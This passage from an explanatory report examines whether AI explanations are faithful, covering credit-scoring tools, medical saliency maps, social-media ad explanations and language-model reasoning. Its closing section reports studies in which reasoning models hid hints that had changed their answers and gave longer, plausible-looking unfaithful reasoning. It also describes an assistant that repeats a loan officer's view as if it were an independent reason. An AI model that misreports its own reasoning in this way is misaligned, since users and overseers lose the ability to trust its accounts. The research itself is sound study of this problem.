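In the United States, the lender is responsible for giving accurate reasons, even if a vendor's software selected them. The lender can recover its losses from the vendor only if their contract or another law allows it. Fault may be hard to assign because a false reason could come from the vendor's method or the baseline the lender picked.

Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to about a year's fees. In the earlier example, the lender would pay an extra $60,000 for a faithful tool if the chance of exposure were above 3%. Suppose the vendor must pay the $60,000 instead, and its contract limits its liability to $100,000. If it considers only liability, the spending is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is above 60%. A lender could bargain for a higher limit, but it would have to recognize the risk of unfaithful explanations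 before signing.

A lender that installs SHAP itself has even less protection. SHAP's open-source licence provides the library "as is" and disclaims all warranties. H2O also disclaims responsibility for errors in its manual and for damages from using the information in it.

### Enforcement against false claims about AI

American authorities have acted against several vendors for exaggerating what their AI products could do, though the three cases described here did not concern explanations. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence for its claims that its facial-recognition software was highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when its accuracy on general text was 53% in independent testing. The Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies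 in 2024 over its claims about how rarely its hospital software invented information.

The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and it could apply the same principle to explanation tools. A promise to "grow end-user trust" is probably too vague to challenge, but "faithful explanations" and "accurate reasons" are more specific, so a vendor making those claims should have test results to support them. Such claims would be harder to disprove than Workado's, which a tester could check by running the detector on texts of known origin. To test an explanation tool, the FTC would need access to a customer's model and would have to justify its choice of test, because different tests can give conflicting results.

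## Why is an unfaithful explanation hard to spot?

Even with full access to a model, a buyer or regulator has no list of true reasons to check its explanations against. Rerunning one application settled the postcode case because the model used a single input. But a real credit model may combine hundreds of inputs, and a small X-ray image has about 100,000 pixels. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the inputs an explanation names, scrambling the model, or training a model whose reasons they know in advance.

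### Removing what the explanation names

In a deletion test, the tester removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and records the model's confidence after each step. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. Confidence will eventually fall whatever the order, so the tester also needs to remove inputs in random order for comparison.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) made this comparison on images of silicon wafers. The deletion score is roughly the model's average confidence as pixels are removed, so lower is better. One network's heat maps scored 0.544, against 0.508 for random order, so they were slightly worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. Another network's heat maps scored 0.221, against 0.480, which is good evidence that they were faithful.

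The tester also has to put something where the removed pixels were, and that choice can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a model that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. In one version of the test they painted the removed patches black. In another they blocked the patches inside the model, so that it worked only with the rest of the scan. These are some of the deletion scores:

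| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches blocked inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

No method did much better than chance with black patches, so a buyer might have rejected them all. But all three methods in the table easily beat random order when the patches were blocked instead. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches disrupted the model wherever they appeared because they were so unlike anything in a real scan. They consider blocking more reliable, but it works only for transformers, the type of network they used, and requires access to the network's internals.

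Another solution is to retrain the model after removing the top-ranked inputs, so that it learns to make predictions without them. When Hooker and colleagues did this, several popular methods did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model, which may use inputs that the original ignored. If a tester deleted postcode from the lender's data and retrained, the new model could use income to refuse many of the same people. The decisions would change less than expected, so postcode would look less important than it was to the original model.

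Deletion can also miss a true reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision, as with the applicant who had both a bankruptcy and a missed payment.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that alters the model and keeps the image the same. They took a network that could recognise a photograph of a bird and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Once every layer is random, the network retains nothing it learned about birds, so a saliency map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

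When the researchers scrambled the network, the maps made from plain gradients changed. So did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine the patterns detected by a network's last layers into a coarse heat map. But two related methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was scrambled.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after the researchers scrambled several groups of layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the originals almost at once. Many heat maps leave out the signs, so a viewer would have noticed little difference. The Burden of Proof's *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cites a 2022 study of another method, attention weights, in which the apparent direction of an input's influence was wrong in 28–48%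 of cases.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The Guided Backprop map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

The researchers ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. This suggests that a map can look convincing because it copies the outline of the object, which is in the photograph whether or not the network uses it.

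The scrambling test can rule out a map that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that a map is right. A program that turned a network's weights into a random pattern of dots would pass, since new weights would produce new dots.

### Planting a known cause

Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a saliency map may highlight that object whether or not the network is trained, because there is little else to highlight.

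The researchers therefore made pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each network had to use. Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, passed. Its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from the maps it produced for an untrained network.

This test comes closest to providing a known correct answer, but it has gaps. The researchers know which object determines the label, but not whether the network recognises it by its corners, size or brightness. Real models also tend to combine many weak and overlapping clues, so an explanation method that finds one obvious cause in the test may do worse on a credit file. Because the tester has to train a special model, the result is evidence about the explanation method in general, not about the explanation a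 particular applicant or patient received.

### Does the map match the doctor or the model?

Many radiology studies have instead tested plausibility, by comparing saliency maps with the regions that doctors marked on the same scans.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran both kinds of test on eight methods. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, they scored how well each map matched the doctors' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224. The researchers also tried using the same picture for every patient, the average of all the outlines in their training and validation data. This picture scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the methods, even though it used neither the patient's scan nor the model.

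XRAI, which Google's explanation service also offers, agreed best with doctors. But it failed the scrambling test. Even when the model's weights were entirely random, XRAI's maps resembled the originals more closely than maps of two different patients resembled each other. A hospital that chose a method by its agreement with doctors would have picked one that barely responded to what the model had learned.

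Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed in 2018, both passed here. This test used different images and a different pass mark, which supports the view that a method's result on one task may not carry over to another.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same scans as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but the brightest point of its map fell inside the right region 29% less often than the point the second group chose, and 66% less often for lung lesions. More recently, for *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked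 a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The maps came from an older type of network that the researchers wanted to improve on.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the maps or the models were at fault. Their networks were very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes, yet the maps' brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The maps may have been faithful, and a useful warning, if the networks were detecting the devices from something else in the picture, but they were wrong if the networks were looking at the devices. Comparing the maps with a doctor's outline can't show which was the case.

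In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested the networks as well as the maps, using three types of network and 1,345 mammogram images with cancer. To find out whether a network relied on the cancer, Jaheen filled in that area using the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell. Jaheen then subtracted the average fall caused by filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

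The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on or very near 58% of cancers in ordinary breasts, but only 44% of those in dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see. About half of the gap came from differences between the cases, mainly in lesion type. The networks also relied less on the cancers in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed the cancer probably showed correctly that the network was using something else.

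Jaheen tested faithfulness separately. In 94–99% of images, removing the pixels that a map ranked highest lowered the score more than removing those it ranked lowest. The result is reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because a map that got the order only slightly right would also pass.

### Can a faithful map warn of a mistake?

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether saliency maps can warn of a classifier's mistakes, which might be what a hospital most wants from them. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular condition.

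At Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM maps fell inside the doctors' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Both networks' maps passed the scrambling test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they were little help in finding mistakes.

The researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the picture, and tested whether this measure could separate correct findings from false alarms. They used a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the original hospital, map concentration scored 0.484 for the better network, while the network's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence raised its score by at most 0.011 at any site.

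In Hanoi, 57% of that network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by concentration made the results slightly worse, so a hospital couldn't assume that a rule calibrated elsewhere would work on its own patients.

For one of the two networks, the mathematics helps to explain why the maps said so little about errors. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the map M satisfies

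Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

where u and v give the position in the map, H and W are its height and width, z is the network's score for the condition, and b is a constant. The map takes the score and spreads it over the picture, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence from somewhere, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct finding.

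A map can therefore be faithful and still not warn a doctor about a mistake. But the study's measure was coarse, because a map that highlighted the wrong lung would still count as concentrated on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't show the maps to doctors, who might have noticed problems the measure missed.

### Two true reasons for one refusal

Testing is harder still when a decision has more than one true explanation. The main reason for a scorecard refusal can depend on the comparison group, and the same is true of SHAP scores. Suppose a lender gives equal weight to income and credit history, and an applicant scores 40 on income and 50 on credit history. For a simple formula like this, SHAP multiplies each weight by the gap between the applicant and some average:

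score for an input = ½ × (applicant's value − average value)

| Comparison group | Averages (income, credit history) | Income | Credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60, 60 | −10 | −5 | Income |
| Approved applicants who only just passed | 55, 75 | −7.5 | −12.5 | Credit history |

Both rows describe the model correctly, and the official commentary on Regulation B, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts either comparison.

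A deletion test can't settle which reason is the main one, because the tester has to replace the applicant's income with some baseline value, and the result depends on the baseline chosen. If the tester uses the averages for all applicants, changing income raises the total by 10 points and changing credit history raises it by 5, which confirms that income is the main reason. If the tester uses the averages for people who only just passed, the test confirms credit history instead. Each explanation therefore passes only the test that uses the same baseline it does.

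Even with enough computing power to calculate exact Shapley values, a lender still has to choose the reference applicants, which Shapley's formula doesn't specify. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit model's inputs into six blocks. There are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to combine an applicant's blocks with those of a reference applicant, so the lender can run them all and calculate the values exactly. But a large score for the revolving credit block doesn't show which reason to give in the letter, because the applicant might be using too much of their limit, owe too much, or have a limit that is too low.

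When a lender uses approximate SHAP scores, the reasons can vary even if the baseline stays the same. Martens and colleagues give an example in which two runs with different random seeds produce different sets of important features for the same applicant. People can also manipulate explanations on purpose.

### What can a feature score prove?

An applicant who reads that income counted against them will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this doesn't follow, even when the software has calculated income's attribution score perfectly.

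The theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which vendors and researchers often see as strengths.

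Suppose a model uses only income, and gives an applicant who earns $50,000 an approval score of 0.4. The baseline is someone who earns $100,000 and scores 0.7. Completeness requires the explanation to give income a value of 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, whatever the model does between those two points. The approval score might rise steadily with income, or it might fall to 0.2 at $60,000 before rising to 0.7. The explanation is the same for both models, but a $5,000 raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt them under the second.

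Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any input and any case if the model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Someone who sees only the feature score and has to say whether the output would rise or fall faces the limit

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of answering correctly when the output would fall, and specificity is the chance of answering correctly when it would rise. Each is measured on the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit. The same result applies to whether the model uses an input at all.

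This is a worst-case result and may not apply to a lender's model. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, including one on credit approval. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The researchers found no way to predict which method would work without knowing a good deal about the data and the model.

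Feature scores can still be informative despite the theorem. In the example with equal weights, SHAP correctly showed where the applicant fell short of a chosen group, which is roughly what an adverse action notice is for. The scores become misleading when someone uses them to predict what changing an input would do. Even that use is safe for linear models, because an input's effect is the same everywhere.

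Fokkema and colleagues, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, proved that methods whose scores change smoothly can give bad advice to people close to the approval line, who would benefit most from good advice. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. Scoring the group as a whole avoids the problem, though the lender then has to explain the group to the applicant.

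Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For one input, the chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to it after n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is how far the tester moves the input, and L limits how steeply the output can change. If L is 1 and the tester wants to find output changes of 1% when the input moves by up to 5%, the chance is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five runs. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That is a small job for a computer that scores loan applications, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could test every combination of pixels in an X-ray this way.

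## What did independent tests of commercial explanations find?

In 2023, FinRegLab and Stanford University tested commercial explanation tools on credit models. Some tools identified inputs that mattered to a refusal, while others did little better than choosing inputs at random. Researchers have also audited the explanations that Facebook and TikTok show to the public. Many were true but selective, and some were false.

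### Four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals

Seven vendors took part in the lending study (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*): Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers gave them all the same credit models to explain. The models had been trained on the records of a representative sample of American consumers. The simplest was a logistic regression, a traditional scoring formula, with 44 inputs. The complex ones were a neural network and a large collection of decision trees, which could use 652 inputs.

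The researchers randomly chose 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10% and treated them as rejected. They asked the vendors for the four inputs that contributed most to each rejection, because American refusal letters typically give up to four reasons. Five vendors supplied them. For comparison, the researchers ran four versions of LIME and SHAP themselves, using free software.

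Blattner and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness.

For the **nearest-neighbour test**, they took an applicant's four reasons and found another person in the data who was as similar as possible on those four inputs. Suppose the reasons are two late mortgage payments, a nearly full credit card, three recent loan applications and a short credit history. If these explain the rejection, the model should also reject someone else with the same four problems. If it accepts that person, something else about the applicant must have mattered. Each tool's score is

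share accepted = (look-alikes the model would accept) / (all look-alikes)

so a lower score is better.

In the **perturbation test**, which Zest AI later adapted, the researchers changed the four inputs the tool had named, in the applicant's favour where possible, and reran the model. They compared the fall in the predicted chance of default with the effect of changing four random inputs, and then the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. The second comparison is more demanding because a credit file contains many near-duplicates, such as late payments in the last 60 days and in the last 90.

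### Which tools did better than chance?

These are the average results on the complex models:

| How the tool chose its reasons | Who ran it | Look-alikes accepted | Change in predicted chance of default | Rejected applicants who would now be approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw SHAP scores | 3 vendors, 1 free version | 4% | Down 4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 1 vendor, 2 free versions | 28% | Up 1 point | 3% |
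| Random inputs | Researchers | 33% | None | 2% |

Three of the five vendors were in the best group. Their tools listed the inputs with the highest raw SHAP scores, meaning those that added most to the applicant's predicted risk. The weakest of these tools had only 6% of its look-alikes accepted. All of them did better than both the random inputs and the closely correlated ones.

The fourth vendor also used SHAP but ranked inputs by the absolute size of their scores, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. If a long credit history lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 8 points and late payments raise it by 6, this method puts the credit history first, whereas ranking by signed scores would put late payments first. The applicant is then told that the lender refused them for something that helped their application.

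Two tools, the vendor's and a free version, ranked inputs this way, and 15% and 24% of their look-alikes, respectively, were accepted. On the logistic regression, changing the inputs that one of the tools identified raised the predicted chance of default by an average of 8 percentage points. A likely cause is that the tool identified inputs where applicants already had good values, so the researchers could often only make them worse.

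The fifth vendor used LIME, but the published LIME figures combine its results with those of two free versions. The worst of the three had 42% of its look-alikes accepted, which is worse than random, but it may not have been the vendor's version. Absolute ranking can't fully account for LIME's poor results either, because one of the free versions used raw scores and all three had at least 20% of their look-alikes accepted.

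LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Changing the inputs it named lowered the predicted chance of default by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for raw SHAP, although raw SHAP still did better on the nearest-neighbour test, by 9% to 18%. LIME's linear formulas suit a logistic regression, which is close to linear. A lender satisfied with LIME on an old scoring formula could therefore get much worse explanations from LIME after switching to a neural network.

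Four of the vendors had also built their own credit models. When the researchers changed the inputs named as reasons for those models' decisions, between 11% and 38% of rejected applicants met the approval threshold. But the order of the reasons often had little to do with the size of their effects. For three of the five models tested, the first two reasons had a larger effect than the other two only about half the time.

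Overall, the commercial tools were no more faithful than the free ones. Vendors may offer better support or easier software, but these results give a lender no reason to pay them extra for faithfulness.

Even the best tools often disagreed. On the complex models, two raw-SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four reasons for the same refusal. This rose to 2.25 when the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broad types, such as "credit utilization". Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is over detail, as when one tool lists 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day ones. That is partly right, but the same sorting raised agreement between LIME tools from 0.3 reasons to 1.5, so broad categories create some agreement by themselves. Two lenders using the same model with different tools could still send an applicant noticeably different letters.

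The study also tested whether the tools could find what drives racial disparities in lending decisions and explain how a model's behaviour changes over time. Some tools again did no better than random inputs. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project, reports that no tool was best at every task.

### What does a good score prove?

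An unfaithful explanation can do well on the nearest-neighbour test. In the postcode case, a tool might give low income as the reason for refusing someone. With the proportions used earlier, 80% of low earners live in the refused postcodes, so the model would accept only 20% of the applicants matched on income. It would accept 50% of applicants matched on an input unrelated to the decision. The low-income explanation would therefore do much better than chance, because income is a good predictor of where someone lives.

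The perturbation test would expose the mistake, just as rerunning the application did. The raw-SHAP tools did well on both tests, so their good results don't come only from correlations like this one.

A tool can score well on average even if it can never report certain reasons. One of the three vendors in the best group considered only numerical inputs that always pushed the prediction in the same direction. Postcode is a category, so a tool with this rule could never give it as a reason, however much the model relied on it. The tool might still score well across 3,000 applicants if few refusals depended on the inputs it excluded.

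Blattner and colleagues could also show only that a tool's four reasons were better than four others, not that they were the four most important. There are about 7.5 billion ways to choose four inputs from 652, too many to try for each applicant. Random inputs are an easy benchmark to beat in a model this large, since many inputs hardly affect any one decision.

Four reasons also explain little of a complex model's decision. Even with the best tool, changing the inputs behind all four got only 15% of the rejected applicants approved. Some applicants' risk was far above the 10% limit to begin with, and the rest of their risk was spread over hundreds of other inputs. A letter can therefore give true reasons but omit most of what counted against the applicant.

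The reasons were also often poor advice. In a separate task, the researchers asked vendors to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex neural network model, the most successful tool found changes that would get 73% of applicants approved, but it suggested an average of 538 changes per person. For about a third of applicants, a vendor's suggested changes didn't involve any of the inputs in the four reasons it had given for the refusal. This fits the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that a correct feature score may not show what would happen if the applicant changed that input.

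The vendors volunteered for the study and produced the explanations themselves, knowing that researchers would test them. A lender's staff might configure the same software less carefully. The tested explanations were therefore probably closer to the best these tools could produce in 2023 than to what applicants typically received.

### Does the right reason reach the letter?

The researchers tested the inputs that each tool named, not the words an applicant would read. Lenders usually translate inputs into standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of residence". The company that supplied the credit data required the researchers to hide many input names from vendors, and few of the vendors offered this translation anyway.

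Even if a tool correctly named postcode, the letter would give a false reason if the lender's software filed every address-related input under "length of residence". A sensible translation of inputs into phrases still loses information, because several hundred inputs have to fit into a few familiar phrases. Blattner and colleagues note that lenders may prefer broad phrases partly because they reveal less about how the lender makes decisions.

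The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that car-loan companies, some of whose models used more than a thousand inputs, had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told the companies to test it and were still reviewing their reports in January 2025. The CFPB didn't say whether any reasons were false. It refers to lenders in the plural to protect their identities, so the finding may concern only one company.

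No one seems to have independently repeated the vendor tests since 2023. FinRegLab (2025) examined machine-learning credit models again, but for their accuracy and their effect on access to credit. Zest AI tested only its own method in 2025.

### Ads the researchers bought themselves

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), by Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, studied the explanations Facebook gives through the "Why am I seeing this?" button beside its ads. The team bought ads promoting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and aimed them at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that recorded Facebook's explanations. As the advertiser, the team knew exactly which characteristics it had asked for, so unlike the lending researchers, it had a record of the true reasons. Of its 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

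In 79 experiments, researchers targeted Facebook ads at people with two or three particular characteristics. The volunteers who saw these ads had all of the targeted characteristics, but none of Facebook's explanations listed more than one.

Facebook seemed to follow a rule in choosing which targeting characteristic to mention. When the characteristics were of the same type, the explanation always gave the one that most users shared. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with an explanation that mentioned only video games. When the types differed, demographic facts took priority and behaviour generally ranked last.

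An advertiser could exploit this rule to hide a sensitive target by adding a characteristic that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. The explanation might then show only that characteristic. Facebook was even vaguer about information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Advertisers could use a broker's data to target people by net worth, for example, but the explanation would name only the broker.

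"Video games" was a true reason, so the explanation was faithful but incomplete. The reader still learned little, as a loan applicant does when the lender discloses the least revealing of several true counterfactuals. Keeping explanations short doesn't fully justify the rule, because "Photography" would have been just as short and more informative, since it applies to fewer people.

Other explanations suggested reasons that didn't exist. In 65 experiments the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people in a certain place. It was always the volunteer's current location, so a volunteer in Nice would see "Nice" and have no reason to doubt it. Facebook listed the location among reasons that "may" apply, so Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading but not incorrect. They don't believe that Facebook intended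 to mislead.

The experiments covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook also runs an auction and uses its own algorithm to match ads with people, so even a complete list of those choices wouldn't fully explain why someone saw the ad.

### Comments that nobody made

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, examined the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

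This reason was false, not just incomplete. Most people who comment occasionally would still find it plausible, since few remember every video they have commented on. TikTok also always gave generic reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country.

The audit could detect only reasons that contradicted an account's history. If an account had commented on similar videos, the same explanation would have passed, even if those comments had not affected the recommendation. The true share of unfaithful reasons could therefore be higher than the audit found.

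*When 'For You' Isn't for You*, a later audit by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), tested TikTok's controls instead of its explanations. Marking videos "Not Interested" reduced unwanted content more than any other explicit signal, but the option was hard to find. When accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topics often took over their feeds again. Researchers could test TikTok's explanations similarly by running two accounts that differ only in whether they comment and comparing the videos each receives.

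### When AI picks the audience

Facebook's owner, Meta, has since made its explanations harder to interpret by changing how it targets ads. Advertisers no longer have to describe the people they want to reach, because Meta's Advantage+ AI tools can find an audience using people's past purchases, their browsing and the behaviour of similar users.

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 ads and their explanations from 201 Facebook users. For 67% of the ads for things available only in one area, such as local events and houses for sale, the explanation contained only generic facts, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. The explanation mentioned the user's interests for another 17% of these ads and the user's activity for 16%.

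A business that serves one town is unlikely to want to advertise to the whole country. Castleman and Korolova suspect that many of these advertisers had left the choice of audience to Meta's AI. They couldn't confirm this, because Meta doesn't reveal which ads use Advantage+. Unlike the 2018 team, they also hadn't bought the ads themselves, so they didn't know what the advertisers had requested.

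Castleman and Korolova call the generic explanations unfaithful, but that depends on whose decision the explanations are supposed to cover. If an advertiser asked for all American adults, the explanation accurately describes the advertiser's request but omits the AI system that did most of the choosing. Similarly, a lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that it lends only to adults, without saying why it rejected them.

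The explanations also didn't help people control their ads. Castleman and Korolova asked some participants to select Facebook's "See less" option for either parenting or weight control. This produced no statistically significant reduction in such ads, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. A week later, most of the ads participants saw on these topics had generic explanations, which gave no clue why the ads were still appearing.

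Meta had added another section to its explanations in 2023, listing things the user had done that influenced the choice of ad. Machine-learning models produce this list, so it might fill the gap that Advantage+ created. But Castleman and Korolova classified explanations by the advertiser's targeting criteria, so their figures don't show whether the new section is faithful.

*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) showed 120 participants example explanations based on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found them satisfactory, though many doubted that the platforms disclosed everything. Those who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, which suggests that general knowledge of algorithms doesn't make people harder to satisfy. It also wouldn't help them spot a false reason without access to the system. The ratings measure plausibility, so they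 are compatible with the failures the audits found.

### What do the tests imply about the market?

The lending results count against one version of **selection against faithfulness**, in which faithful tools disappear because they cost more to make. Raw SHAP did best on the complex models, and it is free. Ranking by raw scores also costs no more than ranking by absolute ones, so the vendor that chose the worse method probably wasn't saving money. Finding out which method worked was the expensive part, because it took a team of researchers and thousands of test cases. Faithful tools could still lose sales for other reasons, for example because they name inputs that lenders would rather not disclose. The study had no data on sales or prices, so this remains possible.

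Indifference fits the results best. Some vendors' tools were much more faithful than others, apparently because of technical choices that buyers may never have noticed. The false reasons on TikTok and the invented locations on Facebook look more like neglect than strategy. Facebook's rule of showing only the most common characteristic is harder to interpret. It would suit an advertiser with something to hide, but there is no evidence that advertisers asked for it.

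If there were **selection for faithfulness**, most of the surviving vendors should do well, and three out of five did. But they may have adopted SHAP because it was popular, and vendors with weak tools may have declined to take part. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the share of vendors with high-fidelity tools could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The better vendors could gain little from the published results. Blattner and colleagues hid the vendors' names and changed the labels between parts of the report, so nobody could identify a company by combining its results. This anonymity probably made vendors more willing to take part, but it meant that a lender could learn only that raw SHAP was a good choice, not which company's tool to buy.

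The social media audits are less informative about this market, because Facebook and TikTok users don't buy the explanations they receive. Meta earned $35.6 billion from advertisers in the first quarter of 2024. The audits do show what companies may provide when the people who read an explanation don't pay for it and have no practical way to check it, which is largely true of rejected loan applicants too.

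These studies tested the reasons from only five commercial credit tools and the explanations on two social media platforms. The credit tests didn't include Google, AWS or Equifax, and none of the studies covered software that sorts CVs or reads medical scans.

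## Do language models give their real reasons?

Patients and doctors increasingly ask ChatGPT and Gemini medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi (2026) warns that these users may trust coherent explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A company using such a model can get an explanation without LIME or SHAP by asking the model to write one. Researchers test these explanations by changing something in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In the latest tests, most leading models usually didn't mention a suggestion that had changed their answer.

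### Planting a hint

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time they add a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, they conclude that the hint changed the answer. They then read the model's chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, to see whether it mentions the professor. The result is a rate:

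faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers changed to the hinted option)

Researchers know one true cause in advance, as in the image tests that planted a known object. They don't know the other causes, so reasoning that mentions the professor could still be wrong about all of them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an expert, and found that the models' explanations never mentioned what had swayed them.

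Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a customer who took length as a sign of care would have been misled.

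Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 10,276 changed answers. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the definition of a mention was broader, and the model may have been updated.

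The scoring method also makes a large difference. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning, and 82.6% when a keyword search backed up by three other AI judges scored the same answers. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked seventh under Sonnet's scoring and first under the other method.

The models most often mentioned hints that involved cheating, such as unauthorised access to an answer key (79.4%). They mentioned the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. Commercial users such as loan officers are much more likely to give a model their opinion than unauthorised information, so their hints are of a kind that the models mentioned less often.

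Even when the reasoning mentioned the hint, the final answer often didn't. The models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers, according to a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### What do current models disclose?

Suppose a loan officer tells an AI assistant, "I think we should refuse this one", and the assistant recommends refusal because the applicant's income is too low. If the assistant would otherwise have recommended approval, it is only repeating the officer's opinion and adding a reason, but the officer may take it as a second opinion.

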